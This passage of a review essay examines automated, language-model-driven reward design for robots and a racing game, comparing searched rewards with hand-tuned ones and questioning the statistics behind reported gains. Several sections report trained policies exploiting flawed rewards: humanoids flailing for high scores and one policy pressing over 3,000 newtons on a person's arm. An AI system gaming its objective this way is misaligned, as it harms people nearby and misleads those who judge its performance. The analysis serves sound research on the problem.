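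However, the prompt in the refined condition also listed common mistakes, such as giving a bonus at every step, and the one-shot prompt did not. When the researchers kept this list but removed the diagnosis of the current reward's faults, the success rate was 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. When they also removed the list, leaving the model with only the training scores, the success rate fell to 68.6% and 11.5%. Much of the gain, at least on KeyCorridor, therefore came from general advice that the model could have been given before its first draft.

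In the strictest test, both conditions received the same advice and a complete description of the environment's interface. Each refined run started from the same first reward as the one-shot run paired with it.

| Model | Gridworld | One-shot | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
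| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Refinement may still help, since five of the six differences favour it and the test had little statistical power. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four runs improved and the other six tied. Excluding the ties, four improvements out of four give a two-sided p-value of 0.125, so even this result, the cleanest of the six, could not have reached significance.

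The original 86.7% on KeyCorridor looks lucky as well. A rerun of the same pipeline with five runs reached only 55.2%.

Selection alone can explain much of the apparent gain from refinement on DoorKey. One-shot rewards averaged 58.3% success with a standard deviation of 47 points, so most either worked almost perfectly or failed almost completely. If 58% of one-shot rewards work, there is a 93% chance that at least one of three works. Choosing the best of three after short training runs gave 92.3% success.

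A small population search did at least as well as refinement by repeated diagnosis, with the same number of model calls and training episodes. The search used Haiku to write two draft reward functions, kept the better one, revised it twice using only the scores, and trained on the best of the four. It reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement, but ten runs were too few to establish either difference.

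Feedback can also be harmful. The diagnosis included a warning about an exploited reward whenever the return was high and the success rate low. Two locomotion tasks had no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero. The warning therefore appeared every round, and the model kept deleting terms that worked. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, this version reached a return of 525, while training on the default reward for the same total number of episodes reached 882. The default reward had reached a return of 453 with the shorter standard training, so the learner needed longer training rather than a new reward.

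### Higher scores and worse behaviour

All these comparisons rely on the score being valid. To check this, two members of the BIRD team rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each policy. They judged whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, whether it moved as they would expect.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation of completion ratings with the benchmark's score |
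|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 |

The two low figures have different causes. On Assistax the raters were more generous than the benchmark, because a video rarely shows whether a tool is touching the right spot. The weak agreement there may be due more to the raters' limited view than to the score. On HumanoidBench the raters were harsher than the benchmark, giving the lowest possible mark in 70 of 73 naturalness ratings, always with high confidence. The policies with the highest reward flailed along, and scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward.

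In the worst case, from the itch-scratching task, a policy that scored well on the reference reward pressed on the person's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The same policy scored poorly on a second Assistax measure, which represents human preferences. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, allows no contact beyond the onset of pain. This comes from a single clip, so it isn't clear how often policies press this hard.

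Both failures occurred because the searches successfully optimized the wrong measure, not because the policy or the design was stuck in a local optimum. Outside Meta-World, most of the searches chose candidates by their return under the hand-written reference reward, so any fault in that reward affected the selection. A better search using the same reward would find the backward hop more reliably. No method, including ERA-S and ERA-U, consistently produced behavior that was both successful and natural on Assistax or HumanoidBench.

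The raters were two people who helped run the study, which the team acknowledges is a small and unrepresentative panel. They agreed fairly well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, and less well on naturalness, with 0.54. Fine judgement matters for the robot arm ratings but hardly affects the conclusion about the humanoids.

### Does escaping a local optimum take an elaborate search?

The argument for searching with islands or trees is that a greedy search settles at a local optimum of the reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers little support for this argument at a budget of 40 policies. The two best methods were the greediest, and one wide round matched five rounds of revision, even though a single round can't improve on earlier designs. The best evidence for the argument is that REvolve ranked first among the published methods, but the study doesn't isolate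 the islands as the cause.

A short search may end before greedy selection hurts its results. Gao and colleagues found the widest gap between RF-Agent and Eureka on two-handed tasks with a budget of 512 policies, whereas BIRD tested no budget above 80. BIRD also left out searches like LIMEN and used only robot tasks. Neither BIRD nor the gridworld study tried all the small edits around a reward that had stopped improving, so neither shows whether any search had reached a local optimum. They do show that a new search method needs to beat a wide first round and a few restarts, with the same prompts, before researchers can attribute its gains to its structure.

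Work outside reward design has found similar results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate search in which language models evolve programs, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. One method sampled programs independently and kept the best. The other sampled further programs after showing the model a random selection of earlier ones that had run. With $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second did so on six, though ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each problem.

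Prompts also affected the results. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best known result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt and in one of three without them. Redefining the problem made the largest difference. On one problem, every method had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. For a robot, the comparable step would be to let the search change the observations or the rules for ending an episode, which none of the six methods in BIRD's comparison can do.

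## Searched and hand-tuned rewards on physical robots and in a racing game

Most of the human-written rewards discussed so far came with a benchmark, and their designers may have stopped tuning once a policy trained reasonably well. Designers have more reason to keep tuning a reward for a robot that must cross an office, or for an opponent in a commercial game. Such rewards are a harder test for automated search, provided the search must meet the same demands as the designers did.

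### Evolving the weights of a fixed reward

Automated reward search is older than language models. In 2010 Niekum, Barto and Spector used genetic programming, which mutates and recombines small programs, to find reward functions that helped an agent learn. AutoRL, a method from Google, searches a smaller space because an engineer chooses the terms of the reward and the search mainly sets their weights.

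In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained a wheeled robot to find its way through buildings with a laser scanner. The reward for driving to a goal had six terms: a penalty for every step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle and arrival. Each agent's fitness was its probability of reaching the goal. The search trained 1,000 agents for five million steps each, which took 12 days. The first 100 agents had random reward weights, and an evolutionary algorithm chose the weights for the rest based on the fitness of earlier agents. The search then kept the best reward and tuned the size of the neural network.

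The best weights are odd because they give 16.1 points for reaching the goal but subtract only 0.12 for a collision. The robot probably learned to avoid walls because each step also adds 0.67 points for every metre between it and the nearest obstacle. A designer who believed that collisions need a heavy penalty would not have tried these weights. The reward that AutoRL found for a second task, following a path, does penalise collisions heavily, subtracting 34 points for each one.

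During training, the AutoRL agent scored 0.90 on reaching its goal, compared with 0.54 for an agent with a hand-tuned reward. In three unfamiliar office buildings the difference nearly disappeared, with success rates of 89% and 86.5%. The hand-tuned agent took longer routes because it kept switching between forward and reverse, but the tests allowed longer episodes than training did, so it probably had time to arrive anyway. On path following in the new buildings, the AutoRL agent succeeded 98.7% of the time and the hand-tuned agent 88.3%. The abstract's larger gains of 23% and 26% are over conventional planning methods, not over hand-tuned rewards.

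The hand-tuned and searched rewards were both meant to make the robot arrive without hitting anything, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But besides the reward, the search tuned the network, the spacing of the points along the path, and how close the robot had to come to each one. Chiang and colleagues report that path following worked well only after the search included the last two settings.

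The AutoRL policies then ran on a physical Fetch robot. The robot followed an 80-metre path three times without a collision and drove through a corridor only 30 cm wider than itself four times. The only observed failures involved obstacles below the scanner's view, such as people's feet. The simulator had added noise to the scanner, the motors and the robot's estimate of its position, which probably helped the policies transfer. No hand-tuned policy ran on the robot, so it is unclear whether the searched weights transferred any better than hand-tuned ones would have.

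### Tuning the reward or the algorithm

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) used four simulated tasks to compare searching for a better reward with tuning the algorithm's settings. The reward search changed the three or four weights in each benchmark's standard reward and left the algorithm at its defaults. The other search kept the standard reward and tuned settings such as the learning rate and the discount factor. Each search could train up to 1,000 agents, using either PPO or SAC, which, like DDPG, learns repeatedly from stored experience.

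With SAC, tuning the reward beat tuning the algorithm's settings on all four tasks, by 489% in distance travelled on Humanoid. With PPO, it did better on Humanoid and Walker but not on the other two tasks. Some of the advantage with SAC may come from the smaller search, since 1,000 trials cover four reward weights more thoroughly than seven settings. This can't be the whole explanation, because PPO had 11 settings and tuning them worked at least as well as tuning the reward on two tasks.

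The standard rewards include distance but also penalize effort and usually hard impacts, so a search that selects for distance alone solves an easier problem. Faust and colleagues therefore ran a second set of searches in which the fitness was the return under the standard reward. Reweighted rewards still beat the hand-tuned baseline, so training on the standard reward was not the best way to score well on it, as Singh and colleagues had also found with the fitness function in their gridworld. Better weights therefore existed, but nobody changed the standard weights one at a time to test whether they were a local optimum of the design.

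Training a humanoid to stand up shows both kinds of local optimum more clearly. Standing requires a height of about 1.4 metres, but many agents stalled at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably after learning to sit up or rise to one knee. The agents had different reward weights, so these postures look like local optima of the policy that reweighting seldom removes. No policy stood up fully when the search selected for height, but SAC produced one that did when the search selected for the standard return, although it kept falling down and standing up again. Some weights therefore did allow SAC to learn to stand, and the search for height either missed them or gave them a low score because of the falls.

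Faust and colleagues also suspect that their baselines got stuck in local minima, because some AutoRL agents were still improving late in training when the baselines had stopped. These would again be local optima of the policy, but the learning curves alone cannot confirm that the baselines were stuck in them.

### Moving a reward onto a real quadruped

A simulated robot can often raise its score by straining its motors or adopting a gait that would damage real hardware. A reward search that uses only the simulated score then favours rewards that don't penalise this behaviour. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, extended Eureka to address this problem. In their main test, a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, had to run at 2 metres per second along a five-metre track.

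They first added a safety instruction to the prompt. It asks for a level torso about 34 cm above the ground, smooth leg movements, small changes in the motor commands and joints that stay away from their limits. GPT-4 turned this into the reward

$$R = e^{-|v-2|} \cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|} \cdot e^{-5q} \cdot e^{-0.1c} \cdot L$$

where *v* is forward speed, *h* is the height of the torso, *q* measures its tilt and *c* measures the change in the motor commands since the last step. *L* is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise.

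Multiplying the terms makes it hard to earn much from safety alone. A robot that stands still in the right posture gets 0.14 out of 1. If the reward added the five terms instead, the same robot would get 4.14 out of 5, and standing still could easily become a local optimum of the policy. But with multiplication, one joint beyond its limit cancels the reward for everything else, which could leave an untrained robot with little reward to learn from.

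The search's fitness function still measured only how close the robot came to the target speed. Safety therefore depended on GPT-4 following the instruction, since a candidate reward that didn't follow it could have the highest fitness in its round.

The other addition concerns the simulator's physics. Real friction, motor strength and weight differ from the simulated values, so engineers often use domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many versions of the physics with these values drawn at random from set ranges. Ranges that are too narrow may not include the real robot's values, but the policy may not learn to walk at all if they are too wide.

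DrEureka finds suitable ranges in three steps:

1. It takes the policy trained on the new reward and changes one physical quantity at a time, recording the lowest and highest values at which the robot still succeeds.
2. GPT-4 receives these limits and writes 16 sets of ranges within them. The robot could cope with friction values from 0 to 10, for example, and one set used 0.5 to 5.
3. PPO trains policies on each set, and the team tests all of them on the real robot.

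When GPT-4 chose ranges without the limits, 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved jerkily and dangerously, often triggering the motors' power protection.

The table shows the results on the track. The human-designed configuration comes from an existing open-source project for the same robot.

| Reward | Physics ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 | 4.17 |
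| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

Without varied physics, a robot trained on plain Eureka's reward did not walk at all, while one trained on the reward written with the safety instruction reached 1.21 metres per second. The instruction therefore seems to have led to a usable gait, but each reward came from a separate search, so the difference may be partly luck.

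Nearly all of DrEureka's gain in speed came from changing the physics ranges. With the human-designed ranges, a robot trained with the machine-written reward was only 0.03 metres per second faster than one trained with the human reward. The human configuration's speed had a standard deviation of 0.44 metres per second, so the two rewards were about equally good.

The gain may still depend on how well the reward and the ranges fit together. Ma and colleagues did not test the human reward with GPT-4's ranges. The human ranges presumably suited the human reward, and GPT-4's limits came from a policy trained on its own reward. On ANYmal, Park and colleagues' joint searches had done much worse than searches for one component at a time, so settling the reward before the physics may have helped DrEureka.

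The best of the 16 also overstates how well the search performs, because the team picked it after testing all 16 on the real track. The average of 1.66 is 26% faster than the human configuration and is a better estimate of what one attempt would give.

The two rewards were also designed for different tasks. The human reward trains a robot to follow many commanded speeds, which increase during training. DrEureka's reward only had to work at 2 metres per second, the one speed in the test. Specialising may explain part of its advantage, as with the robot hand that did better when it practised a single goal. Training the human design only for 2 metres per second, or testing both robots at several speeds, would show how much.

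On a second task, a physical robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible. The human-designed configuration turned the cube 3.24 radians, about half a turn, and never dropped it. On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube 4.67 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds. The best of them turned it 9.39 radians without dropping it. DrEureka's configuration differed from the human-designed one in both the reward and the physics ranges, and the experiment on the hand did not separate their effects.

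DrEureka also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which no human-designed reward existed. The robot stayed on the ball for about 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, with a person holding a strap to catch it, and for more than four minutes outdoors when the team limited its speed. In one published search, a single revision raised the longest average time on the simulated ball from 286 steps to 1,041. GPT-4's output described the revision as adding an exponential to make the height term smoother. But that exponential stays close to 1 at the heights the robot can reach, so in practice the revision doubled the weight on height and multiplied the weight on smooth actions by five, changes that any engineer might have tried.

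In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a machine-written reward for trotting and ran it on a physical Unitree Go2. Their search keeps a tree of past rewards, like RF-Agent's, and uses a model that analyzes videos of each policy. The videos are useful for a trot because a robot that pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the back ones can still score well on speed. In simulation, ROOT scored 86.8% on a measure that combines survival, speed, footfall pattern and smoothness, compared with 79.6% for Eureka. The study compared ROOT only with five other automated methods, so it doesn't show how the reward compares with a hand-tuned one.

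### Racing against GT Sophy

The most demanding hand-tuned baseline is the reward for GT Sophy, a Sony AI agent that has beaten top human drivers in the racing game Gran Turismo. Game designers and reinforcement learning specialists refined this reward over time. It gives credit for progress round the track and overtaking, and penalizes leaving the course, hitting walls, jerky steering and collisions. For collisions that GT Sophy is judged to have caused, one term subtracts the square of the difference in velocity between the cars.

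Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to replace that work with a search. This is a different group from the one behind Eureka and DrEureka, under another researcher named Ma. They gave the language model GPT-4o a one-line goal: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Sportsmanship is hard to express as a number, so the search had no fitness function. It ran for four rounds:

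1. GPT-4o writes ten rewards, and a filter keeps the five that agree best with earlier judgements about which policies were better.
2. The game trains one agent on each of the five.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1, compares every pair of agents using video and driving data from the first few minutes of a race. A formula similar to Elo turns its ten choices into a ranking.
4. A person watches the winning agent and writes a comment, which goes into the next prompt with the reward and its training record.

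To save time, each of these agents trained for a fifth as long as GT Sophy. A search trained 20 of them, so it still took as much training as four GT Sophy agents. Training with the final reward then ran for the full time.

GPT-4.1 was a reasonable judge. It agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 79% of the time. Its agreement fell to 63% when it had only video, so it relied heavily on the driving data. The filter uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues had tested on practitioners. It was probably less useful, because its predictions became clearly better than guessing only after about 100 judgements, and a search had at most 30 by the time it filtered its last round.

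For the final test, each agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. Ma and colleagues counted an agent as finishing last if it spent too long touching other cars or off the track. They set these time limits at the highest times recorded among five GT Sophy agents, so GT Sophy stayed within them by definition. They measured finishing places and distances behind the leader, not lap times, and ran each version of the search ten times.

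| | Full search | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies trained per search, before the final one | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Searches within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Searches that beat GT Sophy's average place | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's distance behind the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres behind the leader, and a human player with over 25 years of experience in the series averaged 549 metres. The best agent from the ten reward searches was ahead of GT Sophy, but seven of the ten searches did not beat GT Sophy's average place.

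Human comments made the clearest difference. All ten full searches with human comments produced an agent within the limits, but only three of ten did when a language model described the agent's behaviour instead. A gap this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. The version with one reward per round also had human comments and kept within the limits eight times out of ten, although it trained only a fifth as many policies. The full search's lead over it, three wins to one, is too small to rule out luck.

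Each search took little human effort. A person wrote one comment per round, and the last comment came too late to affect the reward. But one of the study's authors wrote all the comments, so it is unclear how well the method would work for someone who knew less about racing or reinforcement learning. People had also named and annotated the game data that GPT-4o could use, and the algorithm's settings came from GT Sophy. GT Sophy's developers described their agent in *Nature* in 2022, so GPT-4o may have already learned which terms such a reward needs.

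Some conditions, including the algorithm settings and the limits on contact and leaving the track, favoured GT Sophy, but others favoured the search. GT Sophy's designers wanted sporting behaviour, which expert judges normally assess. The test checked only total contact time and time off the track, so it did not distinguish a car that rams another from one that gets rammed. The search's rewards also had to work for only one car on one track, and it is unknown whether they would work for others.

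The ten searches also provide some evidence about local optima of the design. Ma and colleagues analysed 200 of the rewards that GPT-4o wrote, 20 from each search. All covered progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91% covered smooth driving. When the researchers adjusted the weights in the searched rewards to match the best one as closely as possible, the average correlation with it rose to nearly 1. This suggests that the rewards contained much the same information and differed mainly in how they weighted it.

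They then took the final rewards from two searches that had done badly, adjusted the weights in the same way and trained new agents. One reward improved. Agents trained on the other finished in better places but had more collisions than those trained on the reward it was adjusted to imitate. So at least one poor search had ended with suitable terms but the wrong weights, much like the designer at 0.40 in the two-weight table. This may be partly because GPT-4o was prompted to limit the number and size of its changes.

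Four rounds are too few to show that the search would have stayed there. Ma and colleagues also needed a good reward to find the better weights, so the test shows that an improvement existed but not that the search could have found it alone. Restarting the search is a simpler remedy. If three searches in ten beat GT Sophy, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five will. Running five would require training 100 short-run agents and five full ones.

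## Comparing human and machine design effort

A machine-written reward may beat a human-written one because the machine designs better or because it had more attempts. Published comparisons rarely separate these explanations, since researchers count every policy that a search trains but usually don't count the attempts behind the human reward. Without a record of the designer's edits, nobody can tell whether they had stopped helping, so these comparisons also don't show whether human designs get stuck in local optima.

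### Eureka's budget and the human one

The best-known comparison is between Eureka and the reference rewards of 29 benchmark tasks. Ma and colleagues trained up to 400 policies per task, or as many as 11,600 in all. Each restart took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so a task with five restarts used less than 960 processor-hours.

Ma and colleagues describe the human-written reference rewards as expert work by the active researchers who designed the tasks, but they don't report the hours spent or the number of attempts, which could be three trained policies or 300 for a given reward.

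The headline figures also slightly overstate Eureka's advantage over human-designed rewards. Its 83% success rate (24 of 29 tasks) seems to count ties as wins, and an outright win can be tiny, like the narrow lead Park and colleagues found on ANYmal.

The average improvement of 52% is also affected by limiting normalised scores to between 0 and 3. The upper limit lowers Eureka's average, while the lower limit raises it. For example, if policies score 0.50 with the sparse reward, 0.60 with the human reward and 0.30 with Eureka's, Eureka's normalised score would be −2 but counts as 0. The scale also misleads when the human reward does worse than the sparse one. If the human reward scores 0.40 and the other two score 0.50, Eureka's normalised score is 0, even though its reward beat the human one.

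By contrast, PPO's settings favoured the human rewards. On the two-handed tasks, the average training curve was less smooth for Eureka's rewards than for the human ones, and Ma and colleagues suspect that these settings caused this.

Eureka's less stable performance across checkpoints may have helped it in the final scoring. Each training run on both sides received the score of its best checkpoint out of ten, which helps more when the scores vary more. If a policy's checkpoints scatter independently around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten should score about 0.68. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it should score only about 0.63.

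### Picking a winner from noisy runs

A larger budget can raise the winning score through luck alone. One Eureka restart tries 80 rewards. If all 80 were equally good, policies trained on any of them would have the same average score, say 0.60, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.10 between runs. A search that trains one policy on each reward and keeps the highest score should then get about 0.84, or about 0.90 with 400 rewards. An engineer who trains one policy on one of these rewards would expect 0.60, and would appear to be a much worse designer.

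Retraining removes this bias if the new runs are independent of the old ones. In the example, the average of Ma and colleagues' five final runs would fall to about 0.60, with a standard error of 0.045.

Choosing among the five restarts may have reintroduced some luck. It is unclear from the published description how the team chose the best one. If they picked the restart by its score during the search and then retrained with its reward, the final average is unbiased. If they retrained with the winning reward from each restart and reported the highest average, five equally good rewards would yield about 0.65 instead of 0.60. This bias of about 0.05 is much smaller than 0.24, but it could make a tie look like a win.

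Only part of a winner's lead is luck. Suppose the true averages of the 80 rewards also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best single run should then score about 0.94, and its reward should have a true average of about 0.77. Half of the lead over 0.60 would remain after retraining, because half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between rewards.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* estimates how large this half is. The study trained policies on five machine-written rewards, using the same five random seeds for each, and divided the variance in the 25 results among the reward, the seed and a remainder. The remainder includes cases where a particular reward works badly with a particular seed.

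| Task | Reward | Seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

A reward that wins on a single run is very likely a good one on DoorKey, but choosing by a single run on Hopper is close to choosing at random. These estimates are rough, since the 95% interval for Hopper's reward share is 0 to 63%, but they suggest that a search needs repeated runs more on some tasks than on others.

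In the same study, a careful attempt to equalise training left out the hand-crafted reward. Refining a reward used up to 1,500 extra training episodes, so the researchers gave the same extension to the sparse reward and to the rewards that the model wrote in one attempt. On KeyCorridor, the one-attempt rewards rose from 31% to 55% success. The hand-crafted reward, which reached 29% without the extension, might have improved as well.

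### What the search receives from people

Before Eureka writes its first reward, people have written the environment's code, chosen its observations and actions, tuned the learning algorithm, described the task in words and written the fitness function. The human reward relies on the same environment and settings, so this preparation is not unfair to it. But a designer who starts a new task has to do this work too, often while still working on the reward, and the comparison leaves out those hours for both the human and Eureka.

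Tidy code seems to matter less than one might expect. Ma and colleagues also tried a version of the Humanoid task in the MuJoCo simulator in which the model was given a single array of 376 numbers and a long comment explaining the entries. Eureka's reward still produced a running speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward. But a person had written the comment, and without it the model would have had to guess which number was the forward speed.

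The fitness function is harder to replace, because it guides the whole search and then decides the comparison with the human reward.

### Searches without the fitness function

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, a reward search that needs no human-written fitness function. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, receives a plain-language description of the robot and the task, then writes candidate rewards and three programs for judging them. Each program measures the recorded behaviour differently and votes for one candidate, and the winner becomes the parent of the next round.

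The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using the same small model and five rounds of eight candidates. Eureka had access to the human-written measure. They then trained policies on the final reward from each search, using four random seeds that the search had not used. Lower scores are better for Cartpole, which is measured by the error in the pole's angle (in thousandths), and for Quadcopter, which is measured by the distance from the target. Higher scores are better for the other three tasks.

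| Task | Human reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average search did worse than the human reward on every task, with or without the fitness function. In both cases, the best of ten searches did better than the human reward on four of the five tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that people should run such a search several times and keep the best result.

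However, they picked the best of ten rewards using the same four training runs whose average they report, while the human reward had only one entry. A fairer comparison would train ten copies of the human reward four times each and count only the best copy. The published spread between runs gives a rough estimate of that copy's score: 4.05 on Cartpole, 0.36 on Quadcopter, 7.59 on Ant, 6.17 on Humanoid and 0.63 on Cabinet. Each method beats these estimates on only two tasks. LEARN-Opt's apparent success on Cabinet disappears, because results with the human reward varied so much that the best of ten copies would probably have done better.

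To find out what the fitness function contributes, the researchers also ran LEARN-Opt with human-written fitness functions in place of its own. On Ant, the average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as with the human reward, and the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41, but the best search was no better. On Quadcopter, the average distance fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Humanoid and Cabinet hardly changed, and Cartpole got somewhat worse. So on two of the five tasks, a good fitness function made bad searches much rarer but did little for the best ones.

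LEARN-Opt still depends on people for its description of the robot, which the researchers adapted from public documentation and the simulator's code. They attribute Eureka's failure on Cabinet to a gap between the task and the information the model got from the source code. A good written description is therefore even more important when the search has no fitness function.

RDA, one of the searches in BIRD's comparison, comes from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). The paper used GPT-5 to divide an instruction into steps and score how fully each policy completed each step, from 0 to 1, based on video recordings. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and never uses the benchmark's success rate for selection.

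The team tested it on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench, including pushing a package and making a basketball layup. They measured success with the benchmarks' own tests, and measured alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate how closely videos of the policy followed the instruction.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
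|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, shaped | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

RDA beat the shaped human rewards on success, although it didn't use success to choose among candidates. The usual objection to Eureka's lead, that it comes from choosing candidates on the test measure, therefore doesn't apply to RDA. RDA's lead could still come from the number of attempts, since a search trained 20 policies per ManiSkill task and 40 per humanoid task.

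In the package task, RDA's humanoid delivered the package every time from early in the search, but it leaned on the box with its torso. A fitness function based on success alone could not have distinguished this behavior from a better one, because both would have received the maximum score. GPT-5 gave the behavior a low score for hand contact, and the revised reward gave credit for moving the box only while both hands touched it. Alignment rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human reward.

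The alignment scores are an uncertain measure of human designers. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them. The person who designed the human reward had never seen the instruction to stay behind the package and keep in contact with it. This could explain some of the low alignment, but not the success rate of 0.08. The judge was also a language model from the same company as the model guiding the search, so both may miss the same faults.

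RDA may also have received more training because it continues from earlier policies. On two representative tasks, adding this continuation to Eureka raised average success only from 0.50 to 0.55, and adding the video analysis raised it to 0.83. The extra training therefore explains little of RDA's lead over Eureka on these tasks, though a human-designed reward might have gained more from it.

### What the benchmark authors were aiming for

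Benchmarks exist mainly to compare learning algorithms, so their rewards only have to make the tasks learnable. Once a reward does that, its author has little reason to keep improving it, and a reward that let every algorithm succeed every time would make the benchmark less useful. Many of the human-written rewards in benchmarks may therefore be first drafts that worked. If so, beating them is weak evidence that automated search can design better rewards than an expert could.

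The fitness functions are often loose approximations of the tasks. Ma and colleagues list those used for the two-handed tasks. In the kettle task, the robot is supposed to pour water into a bucket, but a policy succeeds if the spout comes within 5 cm of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. In another task, the robot is supposed to put an object into a bucket, but a policy succeeds if the object comes within 20 cm of it. An engineer who took the task descriptions literally would spend effort on behaviour that these scores do not measure.

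The human reward in the kettle task shows little sign of such effort, since it has no term for tilting the kettle. Its author seems to have accepted the same approximation as the fitness function. The objection is stronger for running robots, whose standard rewards often penalise physical effort as well as rewarding speed. If the human reward was written to produce an efficient runner, a search that optimises only for speed may well produce a faster one.

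The code's public history could help settle this. If a repository contains earlier versions of a reward, researchers could train policies on each version and see whether fitness was still rising when the author stopped revising the reward. A history with only one version would be less informative, because the author may have tried many others before publishing the code.

### Saved labour

Whether the comparison between human and machine is fair may not matter to someone who needs a working robot soon. If a search produces a reward as good as the expert's while the expert does something else, it has saved the expert's time, however many policies it trained. This is true even if Eureka is no better than the expert at designing rewards.

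Whether automated search saves money depends on the prices of computing and engineering time. One Eureka restart used at most 192 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, that is $384, or less than four hours of work by an engineer who costs $100 an hour. Five restarts would cost up to $1,920, or about 19 hours of the engineer's work. A single restart would therefore cost much less than a week of manual reward design, but five could cost more than paying an experienced designer who would finish in a day.

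This calculation leaves out the time people spend writing the fitness function, preparing the environment and checking that the winning policy performs the intended task. The search's typical result also matters more here than its best one. In Cardenoso and Caarls' experiments, a user who ran either method once would, on average, have got a worse reward function than the one that came with the simulator. Running the method ten times gives a better chance of beating that reward function, but the user then needs a reliable way to pick the best result.

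The saving in effort also doesn't show whether people get stuck in local optima, because an automated search that saves effort can be worth using even if a patient designer would have found the same reward.

### A fair trial

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) measured the effort of reward design by timing people as they set a reward's weights with sliders. They compared two methods. In joint design, the person looks for one set of weights that produces the right behaviour in several environments at once. In independent design, the person finds separate weights for each environment, and a program then infers a common reward that would explain all the choices.

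Thirty people took part in a gridworld study, and 60 took part in a study of a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. The researchers chose a true reward and showed participants only the behaviour it produced. They scored each participant's reward design by its regret, the true reward that a robot loses by following that design instead of the best possible behaviour. They tested the gridworld designs in 100 environments that the participants had not seen.

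Across the two studies, independent design took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret. Some of the improvement in regret could have come from the inference program, so the researchers also applied it to the jointly designed rewards, and independent design still did better. The advantage in time was less general, and in a follow-up study with three, five, seven or nine environments, it was significant only with five.

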